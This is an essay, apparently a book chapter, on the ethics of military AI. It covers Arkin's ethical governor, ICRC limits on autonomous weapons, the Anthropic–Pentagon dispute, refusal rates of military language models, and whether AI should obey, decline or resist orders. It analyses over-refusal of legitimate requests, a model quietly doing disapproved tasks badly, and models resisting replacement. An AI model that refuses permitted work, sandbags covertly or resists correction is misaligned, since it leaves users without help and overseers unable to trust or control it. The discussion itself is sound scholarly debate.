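Besides the governor, which acts before an attack, Arkin designed an ethical adaptor that acts afterwards. FoAM's *robot ethics* reproduces the abstract of an early report on the project, which recommends "affective functions" that adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical action. Of these functions, Arkin developed guilt the furthest.

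The system represents guilt as a number, which rises after an attack if the observed harm is worse than the system had predicted. Weapons are divided into classes by destructiveness, and each class has its own guilt threshold. When guilt passes a threshold, the system disables that class for the rest of the mission, so the most destructive weapons are disabled first and the others follow as guilt rises. Guilt cannot fall during the mission, and at its maximum the robot has no weapons it can use.

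Suppose the bombs have a guilt threshold of 30 and the missiles one of 70. The aircraft bombs the convoy expecting at most one civilian death, but observes six. If that raises guilt from 0 to 40, the bombs lock but the missiles still work. If another attack goes just as badly, guilt reaches 80 and the missiles lock too.

The robot's guilt number puts something like an emotion into a design whose appeal was that machines have none. Arkin borrowed one effect of guilt, that it makes people less likely to repeat what they did, without claiming that the robot would feel anything. The number is consistent with fixed rules because it can only take weapons away, so it can never lead the robot to make an attack that the governor would have blocked. But it weakens the argument that machines are better for lacking emotions. A machine without rage also lacks pity and remorse, and Arkin evidently thought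 that at least one of these was worth replacing.

The adaptor is also a crude replacement. Locking the bombs is sensible if a bomb killed too many people because its blast was too large. But if the robot mistook a family for soldiers, switching to missiles would only make the explosion smaller, without preventing the robot from making the same mistake again.

Arkin did not know whether anyone would use any of this. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback, though the Defense Department kept talking to him.

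### A correct rule and a wrong label

Arkin and his colleagues openly made the very large assumption that robots would be able to tell targets apart in the confusion of war and measure their own uncertainty. They thought this was ultimately possible. If it is not, all the logic that follows works on bad information.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, doubts that more engineering will solve the problem. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), its lawyers argue that distinction depends on context and values in a way that no formula can fully capture. They give the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he wants to help the enemy, he counts as taking part in the fighting and temporarily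 loses that protection. Camera footage of the theft would look the same in both cases.

Surrender is just as hard to recognize. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like one raising a rifle to his shoulder. The governor's rule about surrender is good, but the governor can apply it only if something else identifies the surrender.

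The ICRC's lawyers also mention enemy soldiers who use ordinary utility trucks on a battlefield where civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Suppose a weapon with Arkin's governor encounters 200 such trucks, 20 of them driven by soldiers. Its recogniser correctly marks 90 percent of the soldiers' trucks as enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of the civilians' trucks. It therefore marks 18 trucks carrying soldiers and 9 carrying civilians, so a third of the trucks it marks as enemy vehicles are carrying civilians.

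Suppose the robot encounters one of those nine, and its certainty is above the threshold. The truck is inside the kill zone and not near a hospital or a cemetery, so no prohibition applies. It is driving with others, so the obligation to attack enemy convoys applies. The proportionality check doesn't stop the attack, because the program has classed the passengers as enemies and predicts no civilian deaths. The robot fires and records an enemy truck destroyed, as predicted, and its guilt value stays at zero.

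Every rule in this case was correct, and the governor applied each one correctly. But the checks all depend on the same label, so they are not independent layers of protection. Raising the threshold would spare some of the families and let some of the soldiers through. It would not separate two trucks that look identical but differ in who is inside and where they are going.

Proportionality has a similar problem. Arkin's program can estimate blast damage, but a person must rate the military need for an attack from 1 to 5. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying a given object changes as the wider battle changes, so a target rated 4 in the morning may rate only 2 by the afternoon. States also disagree about whether to weigh the advantage of each strike separately or that of the whole attack. Attackers must also count indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, such as the effects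 of damaging a city's essential infrastructure, and an estimate of blast damage doesn't include this harm.

So the governor still depends on the difficult judgment, but someone makes it earlier and further from the scene. A supporter of fixed rules can reply that this is an advantage, since an identifiable person made the judgment and can answer for it. The ICRC agrees that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful. But people who switch on an autonomous weapon have to judge every attack it might make, without knowing what it will encounter.

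### Limiting the weapon instead of coding the judgment

If nobody can write down the judgment, lawmakers can still use a different kind of fixed rule, which restricts the weapon to situations where it needs very little judgment. In the truck example, the recogniser does not have to improve if the civilians have already left, because there are no families for it to mark by mistake. It also does not have to improve if the weapon can attack only tanks, since families do not flee in tanks.

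The ICRC proposes limits of this sort, the most important of which is on targets. The law counts some objects as military by their nature, including tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Others become military only because of their use, intended use or location, like a hotel that houses troops for a week. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, because their status hardly changes between the moment a commander switches on the weapon and the moment it strikes.

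It would also limit how long a weapon stays active, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it can make, and allow its use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Unlike "excessive", most of these limits are ones a simple program can check using a clock, a position and a counter. The presence of civilians is harder to check, but a commander can at least investigate it before the mission.

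These limits are close to what armies mostly do already. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching. They have also accepted similar limits on other weapons. The treaty on cluster munitions, for example, exempts a weapon only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which can detect a single target object and can also destroy itself.

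The ICRC thinks limits are not enough for some weapons and wants states to ban them, including autonomous weapons that target people, whose status as lawful targets can change in seconds. Landmines are the precedent, since a mine that goes off when someone steps on it is a very simple autonomous weapon. In 1996 states agreed to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long mines stayed live. Most of them soon decided that this was inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned those in 1997, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines.

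The other group is weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban could rule out the kind of system that proponents of the character view have in mind. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that "non-deterministic AI" makes weapons far less predictable, and language models are usually non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. A lawyer who carries out a weapons review, the legal check on a new weapon before use, would want to know what such a model will do in situations nobody listed, and a prediction that it will probably act mercifully would be a weak answer.

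Limiting the weapon addresses the labelling problem better than the governor does, but it has drawbacks. An army whose enemy fights on foot and travels in pickup trucks could use autonomous weapons against hardly any of the targets it cared about. The limits also leave some risk. A tank is always a military object, but its crew may be climbing out to surrender, and the ICRC claims only that the risk with such targets is lower.

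These proposals also have a large gap. The ICRC's position paper leaves out software that advises human decision-makers, as well as drones that only lock on to a target a person has chosen. Language models that suggest targets are therefore not covered. If such a model marked all 27 trucks and a hurried officer approved the list, the weapons that hit them would not count as autonomous.

### Where the limits stand in late 2026

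States have discussed these ideas for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. By July 2026, their group of experts had a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft would also require human judgment and control, and testing in realistic conditions.

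The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but objects that it omits the two limits that deal most directly with wrong labels. The draft does not ban weapons that target people. Earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, but the experts removed that limit. The ICRC proposed wording for both. Its ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

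In the same month, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for negotiations. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a decision to negotiate a binding agreement. Decisions there require consensus, and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported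 a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The delegates gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. So this process will produce no new treaty limits before 2028. The weapons remain subject to the existing law of war and to whatever restrictions each army sets for itself.

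The United States and China also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

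Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person starts the mission, as in Scout AI's demonstration. The ban on autonomy applies only to major military actions, and one drone firing at two people beside a road would probably not count as one.

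## The case for an AI that obeys, and the problem of unlawful orders

One simple way to keep humans involved in military decisions is to build an AI that does what its commanders tell it. People who favour this do not want the supplier to train its own idea of good character into the AI, and would accept fixed rules only if the armed forces wrote them. The AI carries out the order, and the moral judgment stays with people who can be voted out, dismissed or put on trial.

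### Why armies want obedience

In a democracy, voters choose a government, the government directs the armed forces, and commanders answer to it for the force they use, but nobody voted for the engineers who wrote a model's constitution. If their model holds fire at the wrong moment, no court martial can try it, and the commander who has to explain the deaths never agreed to its reasons. A soldier who refuses an order risks prison, which gives officers some reason to take the refusal seriously. A model risks nothing by refusing, so its refusal is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

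Refusals can also get people killed. A platoon may cross open ground because another unit has promised to suppress enemy fire. If an AI controls the covering fire and stops because it has detected someone who might be a civilian, soldiers in the open may die. The AI may be right to stop, but the platoon needed to know beforehand that it might. Commanders can plan much more easily around an AI with known limits than around one whose moral judgments they cannot predict.

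Another argument for obedience comes from AI safety. Training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values that nobody has noticed, and if it acts on its own convictions, it will act on the bad ones too. Askell and Carlsmith accept part of this argument. They want Claude not to undermine the people who properly oversee it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. But they don't consider this blind obedience, because a model can let people stop it without doing everything they say.

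Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued bluntly for the government's authority in March 2026. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he told CNBC that Claude models have a "different policy preference" built into them. He pointed to Claude's constitution and warned that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection".

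A constitution seems unlikely to make body armour worse, but the worry about weapons is reasonable. A model that disapproved of a task might do it badly without telling anyone, and its users might find out only in battle. They could cope much better with an open refusal.

Michael's objection also applies to models other than Anthropic's. All models come out of training with some tendencies, and even a model that always complies has a policy preference, which is for whatever its user wants. The government therefore can't buy a model without values. It has a good claim to choose those values itself, but then it needs to say which values it wants and what the model should do when given a criminal order.

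### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these refusals in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for realistic questions that soldiers would ask fairly often and that a model would probably refuse.

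The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model judged whether the reply was a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject), or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. They counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters around the model, which a military customer could get removed. The table gives some results as percentages of replies.

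| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
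| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The veterans picked questions that they expected models to refuse, so GPT 5.2's 95 percent refusal rate does not show how often it would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the three military models. The other models were public versions that their developers have since replaced.

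Still, one model answered two thirds of the questions and another answered hardly any. If the refusals came from sound judgment about right and wrong, the models should roughly agree on which questions to answer. Grok 4.1 Fast answered far fewer when it reasoned first. In one case, tuning a model for military work did not change what it was willing to discuss. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused almost exactly as often as the original, which refused 97 percent of the questions.

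These refusals should not reassure people who want to train character. Soldiers may need to understand how terrorists operate to stop them, so refusing to discuss the subject is not useful restraint.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that closed military models should reach zero refusals. They say that a model must not refuse a "legitimate" query, but all their test questions were supposed to be legitimate, so a model that would help with anything would get a perfect score. A test would need to include both kinds of question to show whether a model can tell a soldier's proper question from a war criminal's.

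### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute about military AI was over a contract, although both sides sometimes discussed it as if Claude had refused to fight. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of separate models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

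In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that where it was legal, it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He said they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough and could not be counted on to exercise the judgment that trained troops show. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

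The Pentagon objected to the principle of a supplier setting such limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If so, his annoyance is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to approve an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly complains of the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

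On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, under a law Congress wrote to guard against saboteurs. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. She found that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models, could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not technically enforce its usage policy. The models do not change after delivery, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before use.

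A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the point about back doors, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

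The majority's point about training also matters for character. A supplier that has trained a model's dispositions can influence what the model does in battle without a back door. The customer can test for those dispositions before deployment, but only in situations it thinks to test.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, said the court would probably agree. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. *美 国방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of August but needed longer because Claude was in so many systems. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said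 the change had not hampered operations. Palantir has an interest in saying this because it runs Maven, the military data platform that used to include Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of other frontier models tuned for military use.

Anthropic's defence of its conduct did not rest on Claude acting as a conscientious objector. Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* quotes the company's court complaint, which describes the model it supplies to the military as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Nossel argues that there are two Claudes, one with firm ethical constraints and one that will do almost anything the Pentagon asks, provided it can do it well. This may be unfair to Claude Gov, which also went through some of Anthropic's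 alignment training. But the two bans were in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see nor prevent a breach.

### The duty to disobey

Armies do not ask for complete obedience. Under customary international law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one so plainly illegal that obeying it is no defence. The statute of the International Criminal Court lets soldiers plead superior orders for a war crime only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

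American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and soldiers who disobey do so at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. When an Israeli military court tried border police who had shot villagers for breaking a curfew, it said that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag.

On the road in Helmand, an order to shoot the person with raised hands would be manifestly unlawful, and a soldier would clearly have a duty to disobey it. An order to bomb the farmhouse because a man with a detonator had run inside might be lawful or unlawful, depending on who else was there and what the man was about to do. Soldiers usually have to trust their superiors on orders like that.

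An AI that carried out every order would therefore be more obedient than the law allows a private to be. People who want an obedient AI reply that the officer giving the order already has these duties, so the machine, like a rifle, doesn't need them as well.

That reply works as long as there are enough people between the order and the killing. A massacre has usually needed riflemen, drivers, radio operators and junior officers, any of whom may refuse. Unlike a rifle, an autonomous weapon might replace the soldier who uses it. Once machines do all these jobs, the only person who has to be willing is the one who gives the order.

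### Many hands, or one hand many times

Claude's constitution argues that people who try to take power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to carry out their policies, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. The constitution therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

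The check has worked in practice. In August 1991, commandos from the KGB's Alpha group refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. In the Israeli case, border police in several villages had the same order to shoot people who broke a curfew that many villagers had not heard about. One platoon killed nearly fifty people in Kafr Qasim, while officers in nearby villages mostly let people go home.

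Nearly fifty people still died, and soldiers have obeyed many criminal orders, so human refusal is not a reliable safeguard. But in an army of perfectly obedient machines, none would refuse as the officers in the other villages did.

An army of machines with good character would not quite replace those officers either, because the officers decided separately, and some decided differently from the platoon in Kafr Qasim. If one model had controlled the force in every village, it would probably have treated the order the same way everywhere, which might have saved everyone or killed hundreds. An army could use models from several developers, but it would then have to accept the kind of disagreement that FitzGerald and colleagues found.

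Attempted coups also raise the question of which side a model should treat as legitimate. Both sides usually claim to be defending the constitution, and a model that can refuse a usurper can also mistakenly refuse an elected government that is putting down an armed revolt. Any developer who trains a model to refuse usurpers has to give it some way to tell the two apart.

### Loyal within the law

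In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever told them to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their masters.

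O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and reason about them, so such an agent would not need coded rules like those in Arkin's governor. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They compare this change to earlier ones such as the invention of corporate personhood.

This proposal deals with Michael's objection better than a company-written constitution does. The law comes from legislatures and treaties, so a model that follows it is not imposing its supplier's policy preference. The proposal also fits the Pentagon's own contract language, because a department that asks for "all lawful uses" should have no complaint if the model declines unlawful ones. The department might still dispute who decides what is lawful, since governments have their own lawyers, who tend to find that what the government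 wants to do is legal. If the model always deferred to those lawyers, it would provide no extra check, but if it never did, it would be making legal rulings for an army in the field.

The law also permits many things that a decent soldier would avoid. A military lawyer approved the strike on the man with the radio and the motorcycle. If Amodei is right that some mass surveillance is still legal, a law-following model would help with it. Such a model might be a good safeguard against crimes, but it would lack the restraint that armies hope to get from virtue.

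### From a question to a drawn weapon

Discussions of machine disobedience often overlook the options between obeying and rebelling. Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who came upon the My Lai massacre, took several of them. He asked troops on the ground to help the wounded, and he argued with an officer. He then landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. Other pilots flew the villagers out at his request. He also reported what he had seen, which helped end the killing.

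Probasco and Jang imagine a drone modelled on Thompson. The example is a useful test because almost everybody admires what he did, but very few armies would buy a machine that could do all of it.

The easiest thing for such a drone to do is ask about the order. If an officer sends it to attack a group of people in a ditch, it can reply that they seem to be unarmed and ask the officer to confirm the target. That takes a few seconds and gives an honest officer the chance to correct a mistake. Asking would not stop an officer who meant to kill villagers, and officers who get too many such questions will start confirming without reading them.

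A warning gives the officer more to consider. The drone might report that it has detected eleven people, including four who appear to be children, and no weapons, and that attacking them would probably be a crime. The officer still makes the decision, but can no longer claim not to have known this.

The drone could also decline to fire. This is the first response that takes a decision away from the commander, who can still use another weapon or send someone to look. Declining therefore prevents the crime only if the alternatives are slow, or if the people operating them refuse too.

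Reporting would bring in somebody outside the immediate chain of command, such as a military lawyer. American troops already have a duty to report suspected violations of the law of war, and a drone could send its video along with the report. A report can help even when refusing would not, as Thompson's did. But a machine that can decide to send classified video to outsiders is a security risk, and it may accuse innocent people. Claude's constitution rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly for such reasons. An army could avoid much of this danger by setting up a reporting channel itself and deciding in advance who receives the reports.

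The drone might land between the soldiers and the villagers, as Thompson did, and this is easier to ask of it because it has no life to lose. Letting it aim at the soldiers would be much harder to justify. A machine that can conclude that its own side deserves to be shot can reach that conclusion by mistake, and the enemy would have every reason to cause that mistake. Thompson was there, had spoken to people on the ground, and had a crew who could tell him he was wrong. I doubt a drone's camera would be an adequate substitute, and the soldiers working beneath it would doubt it too.

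Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether robots should refuse orders. They start from the duty to call off an attack on the wrong target. If a robot detects the mistake before its operator does, carrying on would defeat the purpose of the duty. They compare a refusing robot to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which most people welcome because it corrects a pilot's error. They propose "robot rules of engagement" to settle when a machine may override or disobey.

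The comparison with aircraft also shows what can go wrong. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling when it was not, and software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to stop it. They could not recover, and 346 people died.

### An AI that may decline but never resists

A middle position tries to avoid both an AI that carries out unlawful orders and one that its operators cannot control. The AI may decline an order if it does so openly, but it never lies, sabotages the work or resists when authorised people stop it, switch it off or replace it. This is roughly the position in Claude's constitution, which also warns against using refusals as leverage to steer events. An army could combine this position with a law-following model, so that the law determines what the AI declines.

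False refusals are the most common problem a military AI would face. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result, but a platoon waiting for covering fire would not have time for such a fix.

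Even an accurate model could produce a lot of false refusals, because most orders are lawful. Suppose a model receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful. It declines 9 of those and wrongly declines 2 percent of the others. That makes about 200 wrong refusals and 9 right ones, so only about one refusal in 23 is justified. Officers would soon learn to override the model without considering its objections. This is a strong reason to make refusal the last step. If the model first asked for confirmation, and declined only if the answer made it clear that the order was criminal, many of the 200 wrong refusals might become delays of a few seconds.

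Deception is harder to deal with. An enemy who knows that a model refuses to attack hospitals can paint a red cross on an ammunition store. A commander who wants to commit a crime can tell the model that the people in the ditch are fighters, or divide the job into steps that each look innocent. Deceiving a model that only refuses is at least less dangerous than deceiving one that intervenes, since a false alarm makes it withhold an attack rather than attack its own side. But withholding an attack may still get soldiers killed, and the position offers no safeguard when a model has been deceived about whom it is killing.

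The promise never to resist also weakens the protection against coups. Plotters who control the system can switch off a model that declines and load one that complies. They would need time and engineers, and the engineers might refuse. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude, but it was doing so in many systems during a war, and plotters could have an obedient model ready beforehand. A model that resisted replacement would hinder plotters more, but it would also hinder a legitimate government trying to remove a faulty weapon. Nobody yet has a dependable way to build a model that resists only illegitimate replacement.

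Finally, competent lawyers might disagree about some orders, such as the one to bomb the farmhouse. States also disagree about when soldiers may refuse. Grimal and Pollard note that American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German law also considers human dignity and whether the order serves an official purpose. A machine could have a stricter standard than either. The law excuses soldiers who obey an order of doubtful legality partly because punishing them for an honest mistake would be unfair, and that concern doesn't apply to a drone. But a model that declined whenever an attack was probably disproportionate would be making the commander's hardest decision, and it could repeat the same error across many attacks.

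It seems better for the AI to warn a named officer in these cases and leave the decision to them. That means accepting that the AI will help with some attacks that a court later finds unlawful. A recorded warning could still do some good, because an officer who has read that there are probably six people in the house can't say afterwards that nobody knew.

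## The case that machines cannot have soldierly virtue

Sceptics argue that a machine could do what a brave soldier does without being brave. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers. He understood what was happening to the villagers and risked his life to stop it. A drone could make the same landing, but on the sceptics' view it would understand nothing, feel nothing and have nothing to lose, so it would only be a good imitation of a brave pilot.

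The argument, which goes back to Aristotle's account of virtue, runs roughly like this:

1. People act virtuously only if they do the right thing for the right reasons, with fitting feelings and from a settled character.
2. A machine has no reasons or feelings of its own, and nothing it does can cost it anything.
3. So a machine can behave as a virtuous soldier would, but it cannot have virtue.
4. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should be able to act for the right reasons.
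5. So armies have a moral reason not to let machines make that decision.

Someone could agree that machines lack virtue and still buy autonomous weapons. The case against using them therefore depends on the claim about who may decide to kill.

### Can a machine act for a reason?

Mercy requires sparing someone for the right reason. A soldier who spares a prisoner in the hope of a ransom does not meet this condition, and neither does a rifle that happens to jam when fired at one. A trained model responds to its circumstances, unlike a jammed rifle, but it is unclear whether that amounts to acting for a reason.

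The philosophers Constantinescu and Crisp think machines cannot be virtuous. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* quotes their view that virtuous people's reasons have become part of "their way of being". Such people experience a situation as calling for help, whereas a machine infers a pattern of behaviour from data. If this is right, better training will not make a machine virtuous, because the machine still won't experience situations in this way.

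A machine could then have at most functional virtue, a dependable tendency to do what a virtuous person would do, whatever goes on inside it. Full virtue also requires a virtuous person's reasons and feelings. *Virtues for AI* proposes that people stop measuring machines against human virtue. It argues that AI systems are so unlike us that they need "artificial virtues", meaning dispositions that would be excellent in that kind of system.

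An older argument against machine judgment relied on how people program computers. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out a version by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles, and that a robot cannot exercise moral judgment because it needs such a list. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who doubted that any moral code could cover every case, as do people who prefer character to rules.

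The claim that a robot needs the list is the argument's weak point. As early as 2015, Philosophical Disquisitions objected that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from sample cases, and character training now does something like this. Sceptics therefore have to rely mainly on the claim about experience. They may be right, but they cannot prove it, because there is no settled theory of which things have experiences.

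### Would the victims care?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser believe that the reasons for an attack matter even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions tests this with an imaginary soldier whose moral judgment is sound, but who is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks the wrong target in 20 of every 100 attacks. A machine with no moral judgment does so in 5. Anyone who prefers the soldier accepts 15 more wrong attacks per 100 for the sake of better motives, and the people attacked could fairly object.

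Purves and his colleagues answer that we do care about motives in war. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited racists who wanted to kill members of another race, even if they only ever killed lawful targets. Purves and his colleagues think a machine should also make us uneasy, because it does not act for the right reasons either. They accept that a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh this concern.

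*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) replies that they confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) points out that real troops sometimes act for bad reasons. He would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable in this respect, and even they might die doing a job that a machine could do.

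Strawser had earlier given that last consideration a lot of weight. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) reports that in 2010 he defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that soldiers in a just war should not be exposed to unnecessary risk. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects the three philosophers' argument as unsound. Young's comparison still seems fair to actual armies, except where a hateful commander gives the orders.

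*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires only that a machine do better than the average human soldier. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks this is the wrong standard. Soldiers who deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. He is also unpersuaded if civilians say they would prefer robots to badly trained teenagers with rifles, because an army has forced them to choose between two threats and their answer is hardly free consent.

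Sparrow is right that such a preference does not make an attack just. But if the army is going to attack anyway, the preference is a good reason to send the less dangerous attacker. His comparison also concerns deliberate and negligent killing, but even careful soldiers make honest mistakes.

Sceptics have a better reply, which is that the 5 percent error rate may not hold for future victims. It applies only to situations like those where it was measured. Imagine a model that has learned to spare soldiers who wave their arms at its camera from a trench. It may have learned not to harm people who have stopped fighting, or only that waving means "hold fire". Either lesson gives a perfect score in the trenches. Then the model sees a badly burned man lying still beside a vehicle, and a spotter waving to direct mortar fire. If it learned only about waving, it may kill the burned man and spare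 the spotter.

So why an agent behaves well does matter to victims, at least in new situations. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* asks how a disposition fares over the agent's whole life as well as in the case at hand. For a machine, that means testing the disposition in many situations that differ from the machine's training.

This reply doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. A model could have learned the right lesson without having feelings, and being warm-hearted doesn't guarantee that a recruit has learned it. Researchers can test whether a trained tendency carries over to new cases, but they have no test for whether the model is sincere. Sceptics who think feelings are necessary need to explain what difference those feelings would make to the burned man.

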